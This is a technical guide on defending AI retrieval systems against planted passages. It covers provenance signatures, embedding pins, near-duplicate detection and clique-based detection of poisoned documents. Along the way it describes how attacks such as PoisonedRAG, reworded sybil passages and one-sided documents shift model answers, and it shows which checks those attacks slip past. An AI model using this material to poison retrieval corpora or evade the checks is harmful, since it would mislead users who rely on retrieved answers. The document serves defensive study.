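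Even a true, signed statement can mislead in the wrong context. Orban describes a grant application that cites a university partnership. A research council had signed the claim and the partnership was real, but it had ended six months earlier. The iPhone example could cause a similar error, because Apple released a second iPhone SE in April 2020. If someone republished an agency's signed report on that launch, the signature would be valid and the date correct for that phone, but the report would give the wrong answer to a question about the first SE.

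### C2PA manifests in text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the best-known specification for signing media files. A file signed this way carries a manifest, a signed record of the file's origin, edits and content hash. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes two steps for checking a manifest. The checker confirms that the manifest's hash matches the content and that the signer's certificate leads back to an authority the checker trusts.

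Many image and video formats have room for a manifest, but plain text doesn't. Version 2.4 of the specification offers three ways to provide one for text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all three. Encypher describes itself as the author of the text specification, so its documentation is a good guide to how the methods work. However, because Encypher also sells signing services, the documentation is a poor guide to how useful the methods are.

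For a web page, the publisher puts the manifest in the header of the HTML file or, preferably, links from there to a manifest stored elsewhere. For source code, Markdown and similar formats, the publisher adds a marked block containing the manifest or its address, either inside a comment or at the top of the file.

The method for unstructured text uses invisible characters. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as a black-and-white or a coloured emoji. Since a byte also has 256 possible values, a program can encode each byte of the manifest as one selector and append the result to the text without changing how it looks. A selector takes up almost four bytes on average, so a manifest of 10,000 bytes would add about 39 kilobytes to a report with perhaps three kilobytes of visible text. The manifest contains a hash of the text,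 which excludes the manifest's own bytes because the manifest cannot contain a hash of itself.

*c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another software library, says the manifest is meant to survive copying and pasting between programs that don't exchange files, and that the specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible. Copying and pasting works only if someone copies the whole text. The manifest sits at the end, so copying only the first paragraph leaves it behind, and although copying only the last paragraph may include it, its hash won't match that paragraph alone. If someone pastes two signed articles into one document, Encypher's validator reports an error because it finds two manifests.

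A retrieval system can also destroy the manifest, including its signature, if it deletes invisible characters to expose disguised copies. The operator therefore has to extract and check the manifest before that step. The program should then remove the manifest before splitting the text, or the last passages will contain thousands of meaningless characters. With the HTML method, if the hash covers the whole file, every new advertisement or reader's comment makes the check fail unless the publisher signs again.

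Unicode experts Constable and Hadley (2026) objected to the invisible method in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, telling Unicode's technical committee that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks the rules for variation selectors. The committee discussed the scheme's fragility, security and conformance, according to Unicode Consortium minutes. It recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and asked for clearer wording on improper uses of these characters. Until the two bodies agree, publishers cannot count on other software to preserve the invisible string.

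Publishers can store manifests in a separate repository instead of embedding them in documents, as C2PA's implementation guidance describes. This is useful for text, but only if the checker can find the right manifest, and looking it up by content hash fails once someone has reformatted the text. The guidance also lets a later signer add a trusted time-stamp if the first signer was offline when signing.

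### Signed web responses

HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) with the number RFC 9421, puts the signature in the headers that a web server sends along with a page. The server chooses which parts of its response to sign. For D, the agency's server might choose these, with made-up values:

| Signed component | Value |
|---|---|
| Status code | 200 |
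| Address requested | agency.example/iphone-se |
| Content digest | SHA-256 hash of the page's bytes |
| Time of signing | 3 September 2026, 08:12 UTC |
| Key identifier | agency-2026 |

The content digest is essential because the standard does not sign the page body directly. A companion standard, RFC 9530, defines the header that holds the body's hash. If the server leaves this header out of the signed list, someone can replace the page and the signature will remain valid. The operator must therefore check which components the signature covers, recalculate the digest from the body and only then verify the signature. Signing the requested address too stops anyone from passing off the response as another page.

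RFC 9421 doesn't specify how the operator should find out who owns the key "agency-2026". The agency could publish its keys at a fixed address on its own domain, and the HTTPS certificate would show that they came from that domain. The operator has to save the headers and the body of the page, with the body exactly as the server sent it. If an intermediary compresses the page differently, the digest will no longer match the body.

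Changing advertisements do not break verification here because the server signs each response afresh. But the agency's signature also covers anything strangers have added to the page, so a planted comment like those Graf and colleagues simulated would reach the operator under a valid signature. To vouch only for its own journalism, an agency has to sign the article separately from the rest of the page.

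### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list of signed records. Its operator can add entries, but a Merkle tree links them so that changes to old entries can be detected. Sigstore provides such a log for software. Users log in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that names the account and expires within minutes. The log entry later shows that they signed while the certificate was valid, so they don't need to protect a private key for years.

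For example, the download page for Encypher's own library shows that version 2.1.0 has entry number 1704046350 in the Sigstore log. The signed statement contains the file's name and SHA-256 hash and identifies the signer as an automated build process in Encypher's repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. GitHub vouches for that identity. The entry would look the same if someone with access to the repository had added malicious code.

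SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF project, extends this approach to other kinds of signed statement. Orban explains that an institution submits a statement to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only Merkle tree and issues a receipt. If the news agency had registered D this way, it could not later deny having done so. It could still register another report with a different date, and the log would contain both. Logs help mainly with detection, since the agency can watch them for statements signed in its name that it never made.

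Ordinary handling of text affects the three carriers differently:

| What happens to the text | C2PA manifest | HTTP signature | Log entry for the text's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone quotes one paragraph | The hash does not match | The headers stay behind | The paragraph's hash has no entry |
| A site changes the spacing | The hash does not match | The digest does not match | The new hash has no entry |
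| Another site republishes the full text | Works if the site copies the manifest and the signed bytes exactly | The second site sends its own headers | Works if the text is identical |
| Someone strips out metadata | Lost unless a repository has a copy | Lost | Works if the text is identical |

A log has an advantage in the last two rows because nothing has to be attached to the text. News agencies, however, sell their reports to sites that change headlines, cut paragraphs and reformat the text. A site can sign its edited copy, but that signature identifies only the site, so readers have to trust the site to have reproduced the agency's report faithfully.

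### Restoring the link for passages and embeddings

Preparing a retrieval corpus involves excerpting and reformatting documents. The agency's signature covers the original file, so nobody can verify it using only the second passage of D or that passage's embedding.

The simplest remedy is to verify the signature on arrival and mark each passage from D as verified. This works as long as no one tampers with the database, but anyone who can write to it can replace a passage and leave the mark in place.

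Publishers could instead sign passage hashes. The agency would hash each paragraph together with a document number and its position, build a Merkle tree from the hashes and sign the root. Each paragraph could then carry the signed root and a short proof from the tree, which would be four hashes long for a report of 16 paragraphs. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (C2PA, 2026) uses Merkle tree hashes in a similar way for video, so that a program can check individual fragments of a file. For text, publishers and operators would have to agree on where passages begin and end, and paragraph breaks are the obvious choice.

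A signed passage can still mislead if the system retrieves it without the surrounding text. Suppose one paragraph of D includes the sentence "Some blogs say the phone came out on 15 April 2015" and the next explains that the blogs are wrong. If the system retrieves only the first, the model receives the false date under the agency's valid signature.

The operator can also sign passages and embeddings itself. Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, proposes a protocol for this called VectorPin. Immediately after the model has produced an embedding, the embedding service creates a small record, or pin, that includes:

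source hash = SHA-256(NFC(passage text))

vector hash = SHA-256(the embedding's numbers, stored as bytes in a fixed order)

The pin also names the embedding model and gives the time, the number format and the length of the embedding. The service signs all of this with Ed25519. Every program must write the fields in the same form, in alphabetical order and without spaces, because any difference in the bytes makes signature verification fail. Wanger therefore publishes test cases that the Python and Rust versions must both reproduce exactly.

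Checking the pin's signature is not enough to detect every change. The protocol always checks the signature, but it compares the text or the embedding with the pin only if the calling program supplies them. Wanger suggests checking the signature alone during retrieval and doing a full check in periodic audits. The difference matters for planted text:

| What an attacker does | Signature only | Signature and text | Signature, text and embedding |
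|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the pin | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Replaces the passage text but keeps the pin | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Changes the embedding but keeps the pin | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Publishes a false page that the system ingests normally | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Hashing a passage of 100 words takes microseconds, so an operator worried about planted text should supply the text at every retrieval. Checking the embedding requires more care because some databases rescale embeddings on arrival or store only compressed approximations. The returned numbers then differ from the signed ones, and the check fails even when there has been no attack. To prevent this, the service has to sign the numbers in the form the database will return.

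Wanger designed VectorPin to guard against insiders who smuggle confidential data out of a company by hiding it in embeddings. The experiments show why a signature can be better than a search for odd-looking embeddings. When Wanger hid data by rotating embeddings slightly, two standard anomaly detectors scored between 0.496 and 0.508 across four embedding models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rotation changes the vector hash, so the altered embeddings fail the full check. The check also protects a retrieval corpus against an intruder who moves a passage's embedding closer to a targeted question.

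Coordinated injection usually falls in the last row of the table. If the crawler fetches passage A from the gadget blog, the embedding service will sign it like any other passage. Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin cannot verify what happened before ingestion, and recommends combining it with signatures on the source documents. An operator could connect the two by putting the publisher's identity and the hash of its signed file in the pin's field for extra signed data. The same field can hold a record number and the name of the collection. Without these, someone can copy a passage with its embedding and pin from one collection to another, and every check will still pass.

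### How many publishers and vendors sign

In a May 2026 paper, Wanger surveyed the documentation of seven widely used embedding stores, including Pinecone, Qdrant and Chroma, and found that none offered provenance attestation as a built-in feature. Customers can add their own checks, which the survey didn't cover.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found the same gap among larger vendors. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock all return the sources their systems retrieved, but none provides cryptographic provenance for retrieval corpora. The models themselves generate the citations, so a citation doesn't prove that the cited page contained the claim. Ansari worked from documentation dated 22 May 2026, and these products change quickly.

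The vendors already have the technology. Ansari notes that Anthropic and Google sign records of their models' reasoning so that their own systems can detect changes when a customer sends the records back. They don't sign the documents their models read. Ansari still rates the logging of retrieved sources as ready for use, because the rating covers whether a commercial product exists. In a separate assessment against twelve combinations of attacker and skill level, Ansari judged the logging partly adequate for four, inadequate for two and irrelevant to the other six.

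Reliable figures for the share of web text that carries a publisher's signature are hard to find, but the share is probably small, since the Unicode committee was still debating C2PA's invisible method in 2026. HTTP Message Signatures have attracted more attention for a different purpose, letting AI agents sign their requests so that websites can recognise them. Signing requests this way doesn't help a reader verify who published a document.

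Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, which may increase the amount of marked text. Constable and Hadley suspect that this requirement prompted C2PA's work on plain text, and they report that Microsoft planned to argue for exempting plain text. Even if plain text isn't exempted, a mark showing that a model generated a text doesn't identify who published it, and an attacker can use a model that adds no mark.

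### What a missing signature tells an operator

With so few signed pages, an operator needs to know how suspicious an unsigned one is. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let g be the share of honest pages that carry a valid signature and b the share of malicious ones. A missing signature multiplies the odds that a page is malicious by:

(1 − b) / (1 − g)

Suppose at first that attackers never sign, so b is 0. If 2% of honest pages are signed, the factor is 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02. If 95% are signed, it is 1 / 0.05, or 20. To turn such a factor Λ into a probability, the operator also needs P, the share of all pages that are malicious. The formula is one that Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva use for evidence in court:

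probability = ΛP / (ΛP + 1 − P)

In a corpus of 100,000 pages, 100 of them malicious, P is 0.1%. If 2% of honest pages are signed, 97,902 honest pages lack a signature and an unsigned page has a 0.102% chance of being malicious, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of malice. If 95% are signed, 4,995 honest pages lack a signature and the chance rises to about 2%, so most unsigned pages are still honest. Blocking unsigned pages would remove 98% of the honest pages in the first case and 5% in the second.

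These numbers assume that attackers won't respond, but signing costs them almost nothing. A valid signature multiplies the odds of malice by b / g, so both factors shift as attackers begin to sign:

| Malicious pages signed | 2% of honest pages signed: factor if unsigned | Factor if signed | 95% of honest pages signed: factor if unsigned | Factor if signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.02 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
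| 50% | 0.51 | 25 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 47.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.05 |

If attackers sign as often as honest publishers, a signature doesn't help distinguish malicious pages from honest ones. If attackers usually sign and honest publishers rarely do, a signature is a warning sign, and a system that gives every signed page a bonus would favour the attackers.

The operator learns much more by checking whether a particular publisher signed. Suppose the news agency has announced that it signs its reports and does so for 99.9% of them. An attacker without the agency's key cannot produce its signature. If a report claims to come from the agency's own site but has no signature, the odds that it is forged are multiplied by 1 / 0.001, or 1,000. This is true even if almost no one else on the web signs their documents.

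A missing signature is much weaker evidence of forgery for copies on other sites. If 60% of honest copies have lost the agency's signature through reformatting, a missing signature multiplies the odds of forgery by only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. An operator who has the signed original can learn more by comparing the copy's wording with it.

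## Finding copies with similar wording: shingles, MinHash and SimHash

An operator who has both a signed agency report and a suspicious copy can read them side by side. Finding such pairs among millions of documents is harder, and exact hashes only match texts that are identical after normalisation. Search engines faced this problem in the 1990s, when mirrored and lightly edited pages began to fill their indexes. The methods their engineers developed are still the usual way to find near-duplicates.

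### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

A shingle is a run of consecutive words. To collect a text's shingles of length three, a program converts the text to lower case, removes the punctuation, slides a window three words wide along it and keeps every different run. Suppose the iPhone passages contain these made-up sentences:

| Passage | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A | Apple released the first iPhone SE on 15 April 2015 |
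| B | Apple launched the first iPhone SE on 15 April 2015 |
| C | The original SE went on sale on 15 April 2015 |
| D | Apple released the first iPhone SE on 31 March 2016 |

Each sentence has ten words and therefore eight shingles. A and B compare as follows:

| Only in A | In both | Only in B |
|---|---|---|
| apple released the | the first iphone | apple launched the |
| released the first | first iphone se | launched the first |
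| | iphone se on | |
| | se on 15 | |
| | on 15 april | |
| | 15 april 2015 | |

Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 6 / 10 = 0.6

Broder proposed this measure for web pages in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), under the name "resemblance". It is awkward for finding planted claims because it can score a true sentence above a reworded copy of the false one. C, which rewrites A and repeats its false date, shares only "on 15 april" and "15 april 2015" with A, so their similarity is 2/14, or 0.14. D, which gives the correct date, shares the first five shingles with A, so their similarity is 5/11, or 0.45.

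The effect is stronger in longer texts. If someone copies a 100-word passage of D and changes only the three words of the date, 89 of its 96 five-word shingles survive and the similarity is 0.86. A group of near-duplicates can therefore contain both a true report and a forgery of it. An operator who deletes all but one member of each group may keep the forgery, so it is safer to keep every member and look at the words that differ.

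Broder also defined containment, which is the share of A's shingles that appear in B:

c(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Suppose someone pastes a 100-word text as a comment under an article, and the resulting page has 2,000 words. All 96 of the comment's five-word shingles appear among the page's 1,996. The containment is 1, but the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.05, so a search that compares whole pages by Jaccard similarity would miss the comment.

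### MinHash signatures

Comparing full sets of shingles takes a lot of memory. According to the chapter *Finding Similar Items* in the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, a document's shingles take about four times as much space as the document, even after each one is hashed to four bytes. (The chapter mostly uses shingles of characters instead of words.) The chapter suggests replacing the 200,000 bytes of shingles from a 50,000-byte document with a 1,000-byte signature. Comparing two signatures usually gives the documents' similarity to within a few percent.

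MinHash produces such a signature. The program applies a hash function to every shingle in the text and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with a second function, a third and so on, using the same functions for every document. The list of minimum values is the signature. To estimate the similarity of two documents, the program counts the positions at which their signatures agree. Here is a made-up result for A and B with five functions:

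| Function | Shingle with the smallest hash in A | Shingle with the smallest hash in B | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iphone se on | iphone se on | Yes |
| 2 | 15 april 2015 | 15 april 2015 | Yes |
| 3 | released the first | on 15 april | No |
| 4 | the first iphone | the first iphone | Yes |
| 5 | se on 15 | apple launched the | No |

Three of the five agree, which gives an estimate of 0.6, the same as the real similarity. A and B have ten different shingles between them, and they share six. A good hash function puts the ten in a random order, so each is equally likely to come first. If a shared shingle comes first, it is the minimum for both texts and the signatures agree. If the first shingle belongs to only one text, the other text must have a different minimum. The chance of agreement is therefore 6/10, which is the Jaccard similarity, and the same argument works for any two sets.

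Each function amounts to one toss of a biased coin, so the estimate from n functions has a standard error of:

√(J(1 − J) / n)

For A and B, the error is about 0.10 with 25 functions, 0.05 with 100 and 0.024 with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many functions. Broder's original version uses a single function and keeps its several smallest values, with a similar effect. He considered 100 values reasonable and 200 more than enough. He calculated a less than 0.1% chance that any pair of documents on the entire web with a resemblance below 50% would be estimated at above 90%.

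### Banding: choosing which pairs to compare

Signatures make each comparison fast, but there are still too many pairs to compare. Leskovec (2024) calculates in *CS246*, a Stanford course on data mining, that at a million comparisons per second, comparing every pair among a million documents would take about five days, and ten million documents would take more than a year. Almost all of those comparisons would be between documents with nothing in common.

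Banding avoids most of it. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r values and files the document under the contents of each band. Two documents become a candidate pair if all r values agree in at least one band. For a pair with Jaccard similarity s, the probability follows in four steps:

- All r values in a given band agree with probability s^r.
- At least one of them differs with probability 1 − s^r.
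- All b bands contain a difference with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- At least one band matches completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Leskovec's example uses 100 values in 20 bands of five. For a pair with similarity 0.8, each band matches with probability 0.8^5, or 0.328. The chance that all 20 bands fail to match is 0.672^20, or about 0.0004, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.9996. The probability of becoming a candidate falls to 0.47 at similarity 0.5 and 0.05 at similarity 0.3. Because it changes steeply in the middle of the similarity range, banding works almost like a threshold.

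Other layouts move the steep part. The last row of this table assumes a million documents in which every pair has a similarity of 0.05:

| Similarity | 10 bands of 10 | 20 bands of 5 | 40 bands of 4 | 50 bands of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.9996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Candidate pairs at 0.05 | Fewer than 1 | 3 million | 125 million | 59 billion |

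With 20 bands of five, the program misses more than half of the pairs with a similarity of 0.5. An operator who wants to find most of them can use 40 bands of four, which needs 160 hash values per document and produces many more candidates. Shortening the bands further to find rewritten copies doesn't work. Fifty bands of two would make A and C a candidate pair nearly two times in three, but would also select 59 billion pairs of unrelated documents.

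### SimHash and Hamming distance

SimHash, which the computer scientist Moses Charikar devised, summarises a whole document in one short fingerprint, often 64 bits long. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, describe the calculation. The program gives each word or phrase a weight, usually higher for rare words, and hashes it to a string of bits. For each position in the string, it adds the weight if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. A positive total becomes a 1 in the fingerprint and any other total becomes a 0. With four bits and made-up values:

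| Word | Weight | Hash | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iphone | 3 | 1011 | +3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| april | 2 | 0110 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| released | 2 | 1100 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | | +3 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Fingerprint | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we replace "released" with "launched", whose hash is 1101, the last total becomes +3 and the fingerprint changes from 1110 to 1111. The Hamming distance between two fingerprints is the number of positions at which they differ, which here is 1.

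Each bit of two documents' SimHash fingerprints differs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the documents' vectors of word weights, so the expected Hamming distance is proportional to θ. Manku and colleagues set the limit at three bits out of 64, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.99. At that setting, SimHash finds only pages that use nearly the same words in nearly the same proportions.

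Finding fingerprints within three bits of a given one is difficult because there are 41,664 ways to change exactly three bits out of 64. Manku and colleagues divide the fingerprint into blocks. With four blocks of 16 bits, three differences can affect at most three blocks, so at least one must match exactly. The program keeps four copies of the list of fingerprints, each sorted by a different block, and looks up the new fingerprint in each. For 8 billion pages, a lookup in one copy would return about a quarter of a million fingerprints to check. Using 20 copies, each sorted by a different set of three blocks out of six, reduces that to about eight.

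MinHash is usually better than SimHash for finding lightly edited copies. It needs more space, but it works at lower similarities, and the operator can set the threshold by changing the bands. It also accounts for word order, which SimHash ignores when its features are single words. SimHash suits a crawler that must decide quickly whether it already has a page, since a 64-bit fingerprint takes only eight bytes.

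Organisations that want to compare holdings need to calculate fingerprints the same way. The International Standard Content Code, published as ISO 24138 in 2024, is an identifier designed for this purpose. It combines an ordinary hash of the file with parts that change only slightly when the content changes slightly.

### From pairs to groups

A candidate pair has only matched in one band, so the program has to check it before relying on it. It then builds groups from the pairs that pass:

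1. Compare the full signatures of each candidate pair, then the shingles themselves, and discard pairs below the chosen threshold.
2. Put every document in a group of its own.
3. For each remaining pair, merge the two documents' groups unless they are already the same.

The results are connected components, groups in which a chain of links connects any two members. The third step uses union-find, a standard algorithm that records one representative for each group so that merging is quick.

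In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues applied this to 30 million documents that AltaVista had collected in April 1996. They used ten-word shingles, kept one in 25, and linked documents with an estimated similarity of at least 0.5. They sorted the shingles and counted how many each pair of documents shared, rather than using banding. The calculation took about 10.5 days of processor time and found 3.6 million groups containing 12.3 million documents. In 2.1 million of these groups, all the documents were identical. The other 1.5 million included documents that exact hashing could not have grouped.

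Connected components can also join documents that have nothing in common. Suppose X is a false story and Z is an unrelated agency report, each with 300 shingles. A third page, Y, is a weekly round-up that reprints both. Y has 604 shingles, including four that cross the join between the two texts. The similarities are:

J(X, Y) = 300 / 604 ≈ 0.50

J(Y, Z) = 300 / 604 ≈ 0.50

J(X, Z) = 0

With a threshold of 0.4, the program links X to Y and Y to Z, so all three end up in one group. This is called chaining. A busy round-up site could chain hundreds of unrelated stories into one group that looks like an enormous campaign.

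A higher threshold limits how different the documents at the ends of a chain can be. Broder notes that 1 − J behaves like a distance, so going from X to Z directly is never further than going through Y. If every link has a similarity of at least t, the documents at the ends of a chain of k links have a similarity of at least 1 − k(1 − t). At a threshold of 0.9, this minimum is 0.8 for two links. At 0.8, it is 0.6 for two links and zero for five, and at 0.5 it is already zero for two.

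Broder also describes a way to avoid long chains: a new document is added to a group only if it resembles the group's representative. The result then depends on the order in which the documents arrive. Another option is to keep the connected components but count the links in each. Ten near-identical copies have 45 links, whereas ten documents in a simple chain have nine. A low count is a reason to inspect the documents that connect the group, but not to discard it, because a story that several authors edit in turn can become very different from its first version.

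### How search-engine researchers tested the methods

Nobody had compared the accuracy of shingling and SimHash on real web pages until Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, ran both on 1.6 billion pages from Google's crawler. Exact duplicates were already gone. The shingling method used eight-word shingles and 84 minimum values in six bands of 14, and counted a pair if at least two bands matched. SimHash used 384 bits, of which at least 372 had to agree. Henzinger then had a person judge a random sample of 1,910 pairs from the first method and 1,872 from the second. Precision is the share of those pairs that were correct:

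| | Shingling | SimHash |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all pairs | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Precision, both pages on the same site | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Precision, pages on different sites | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Share of pairs on the same site | 92% | 74% |

The main cause of the errors was boilerplate, meaning the menus, headings and standard text that a site repeats on every page. A US database of genetic sequences supplied 19% of the pairs that shingling found. Its pages were 200 to 400 words long and differed only in the 10 to 30 consecutive words that made up their content. SimHash had more trouble with a British business directory whose pages shared about 1,000 words and differed in one to five, including the telephone number.

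SimHash did better overall mainly because more of its pairs were on different sites, where both methods did well. Only about 4% of the pairs found by either method met the other's threshold, so Henzinger tried using SimHash to filter the pairs that shingling had found, with a looser limit of 355 matching bits. This raised precision to 0.79 and kept 79% of the correct pairs.

The high precision across sites is encouraging for anyone looking for campaigns, but much of it comes from pairs of pages that differed only in a web address in the text. Most of these pages were advertisements for domains that were for sale. Such pairs made up 108 of the 152 cross-site pairs from shingling and 406 of the 479 from SimHash. Among the rest, roughly half of the 44 shingling pairs and roughly a third of the 73 SimHash pairs were correct. These samples are small, and Henzinger's definition of a correct pair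 was strict. It allowed for differences such as a time stamp or a visitor counter, but not for an editor's changes to a news story.

The shingling settings were also strict. They would find 88% of pairs at a similarity of 0.95, 42% at 0.9 and only 3% at 0.8, according to the banding formula adapted to require two matching bands. Henzinger could not measure how many near-duplicates both methods missed, because nobody can find them all by hand among 1.6 billion pages. An operator can therefore learn a lot from the study about false alarms from boilerplate, but little about how many edited copies a search will miss.

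Manku and colleagues, also working with Google's data, did estimate recall, the share of near-duplicates that a method finds. They sampled pairs of 64-bit SimHash fingerprints from 8 billion pages, with equal numbers of pairs at each distance from one to ten differing bits, and judged them by hand. With a limit of three differing bits, precision and recall were both about 0.75. Real recall was probably lower, because the sample left out near-duplicates that differed in 11 or more bits.

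These evaluations are two decades old, so their exact rates are mainly of historical interest. But boilerplate is still a problem because sites still build pages from templates.

### Settings for finding campaigns

A search engine removes near-duplicates to save space and can miss some without much harm. An operator looking for coordinated injection cares more about edited copies on apparently independent sites, and so needs different settings.

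#### Shingle length

One changed word affects every shingle that includes it, so long shingles are more sensitive to edits. These figures are for a 100-word passage in which no shingle occurs twice:

| Shingle length | Similarity after changing one word in the middle | Similarity after changing every tenth word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 5 words | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 10 words | 0.80 | 0 |

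Ten-word shingles, which Broder and colleagues used, would miss a copy in which someone had replaced every tenth word with a synonym. Very short shingles would match unrelated texts, since common phrases such as "one of the" appear in almost any English text. Three to five words is a reasonable range for passages.

A similarity threshold that works for full articles may be too high for short planted passages. The planted texts in the PoisonedRAG tests were about 30 words long before the attacker added the question. Changing one word in the middle of such a text lowers its similarity to the original to 0.68 with five-word shingles and 0.81 with three-word shingles.

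#### Passages and whole documents

Comparing passages solves the problem of the pasted comment, but fixed passages of 100 words can split a copied text. If a 100-word copy begins halfway through a passage, half of it falls into that passage and half into the next. Its similarity to each is only 0.32, so 20 bands of five would probably miss both matches.

Cutting at paragraph breaks usually avoids this. Another solution is to start a new 100-word window every 50 words. In the worst case, two windows then each contain 75 words of the copied text, so each has a similarity of 0.59 and a 77% chance of becoming a candidate. Overlapping the windows doubles the number of passages to hash. An operator can use them only for the duplicate search and leave the passages that the system retrieves unchanged.

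#### Boilerplate

In a search on raw pages, boilerplate creates false matches and hides real ones. Suppose each page has 900 shingles of menus and standard text and 100 shingles of article text. Two different articles on the same site then have a similarity of 900/1,100, or 0.82. The same article on two sites with different templates has a similarity of 100/1,900, or 0.05.

One remedy is to extract the article from the page before making shingles. When extraction is unreliable, *Finding Similar Items* suggests using only shingles that consist of a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "for") and the two words after it. Ordinary prose contains many more stop words than menus and advertisements do, so most of the shingles come from the article.

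Broder and colleagues ignored any shingle that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. Nearly all of these shingles came from automatically generated text, and they slowed the program because the number of document pairs grows with the square of the number of documents sharing a shingle. This rule is risky when looking for coordinated content, because a planted text that appears with slight variations on 1,001 pages would lose its shared shingles and might go undetected. Counting the sites as well as the documents where a shingle appears, as with exact duplicates, helps distinguish such a text from a menu that one site repeats on every page.

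#### Comparisons across domains

Henzinger's results suggest searching across sites first, because boilerplate causes fewer errors there. The program can drop candidate pairs from the same site before checking them, which would have removed 92% of the shingling pairs in that study.

This makes the definition of a site important. Henzinger removed everything before the first dot if a domain name had at least two dots. That correctly groups www.agency.example with news.agency.example, but it also reduces agency.co.uk to co.uk, merging it with other British companies. The rule would also treat every blog on a free hosting service as part of one site, and an attacker could create many accounts on such a service. The Public Suffix List, which volunteers maintain with Mozilla's support, gives better boundaries because it includes many domain endings under which different people can register names.

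Forums are an exception to searching across domains, because one person can post under many names on the same site. For forums, the operator should compare individual posts within the site, leaving out the rest of the page.

#### Translation

A Russian translation of A shares no three-word shingles with the English text, so a campaign that publishes in several languages forms at least one separate group in each. The operator can translate every document into one language before making shingles, and keep the original for checking. But two translation programs may produce different wording, just as A has "released" where B has "launched", a single difference that lowered the similarity of those sentences to 0.6. Translated texts therefore need short shingles and a lower threshold, which produce more false matches. If the wording differs too much even for these settings, comparing embeddings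 works better.

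## Finding rewritten copies across the corpus: embeddings and similarity graphs

Shingles fail to connect passage A with C, which repeats A's false date in other words. An attacker can reword every planted passage this way. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) tested sets of six planted passages with deliberately varied wording. Pairs of passages within a set had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.32, based on single words. A filter that flagged pairs at 0.6 or above caught none of these sets, although it caught every set of nearly identical passages. Embeddings offer another way to find reworded sets because they don't depend on shared wording.

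### Why planted passages lie close together

All the passages planted for one question have to match that question and support the same false answer.

Matching the question already limits how far apart the passages can be. If two embeddings each lie at an angle θ from the question's embedding, the angle between them is at most 2θ. With c for the cosine similarity of each passage to the question:

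cos(passage 1, passage 2) ≥ 2c² − 1

A and B each have a similarity of 0.91 to the iPhone question, so their similarity to each other is at least 0.66. This lower bound falls quickly, to −0.02 at c = 0.7, which rules out almost nothing. The bound also applies to honest passages. The agency's report D answers the same question, so it can't be far from A either.

Planted texts resemble each other mostly because of how attackers write them. In the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, every planted text begins with the question and then argues for the same answer. An attacker who argues for an opinion can vary the texts more than one who plants a false release date, because two essays against the same policy can use different arguments. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted model-written documents that were accurate but took only one side of controversial questions. The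 median similarity of a planted document to its nearest neighbour was 0.798, hardly higher than the 0.772 for human-written documents, and no pair exceeded 0.95. The planted documents still shifted the answers of all four models tested.

### CleanBase step by step

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, turned this closeness into a detection method. CleanBase scans the whole corpus before the system answers any questions, so it adds nothing to the time a user waits. It has four steps:

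1. Compute an embedding for every document. The main tests used an encoder called Contriever-msmarco, which produces 768 numbers per document.
2. Link each document to its k nearest neighbours, the documents with the highest cosine similarity to it. Two documents are linked if either is among the other's k nearest. The default is k = 10.
3. Take a random half of the links and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities. Keep only links whose similarity exceeds τ = μ + zσ. The default is z = 2.5.
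4. Flag every document that belongs to a clique, a group of at least three documents in which each is linked to all the others.

Here is a toy corpus of eight documents with k = 2 and made-up similarities:

| Document | Nearest neighbour | Second nearest |
|---|---|---|
| A, the gadget blog's false story | B (0.97) | C (0.93) |
| B, A with one word changed | A (0.97) | C (0.92) |
| C, A in other words | A (0.93) | B (0.92) |
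| D, the agency's report | A (0.88) | E (0.80) |
| E, the encyclopedia article | D (0.80) | F (0.71) |
| F, a review of the phone's camera | E (0.71) | D (0.64) |
| G, a bread recipe | H (0.62) | F (0.31) |
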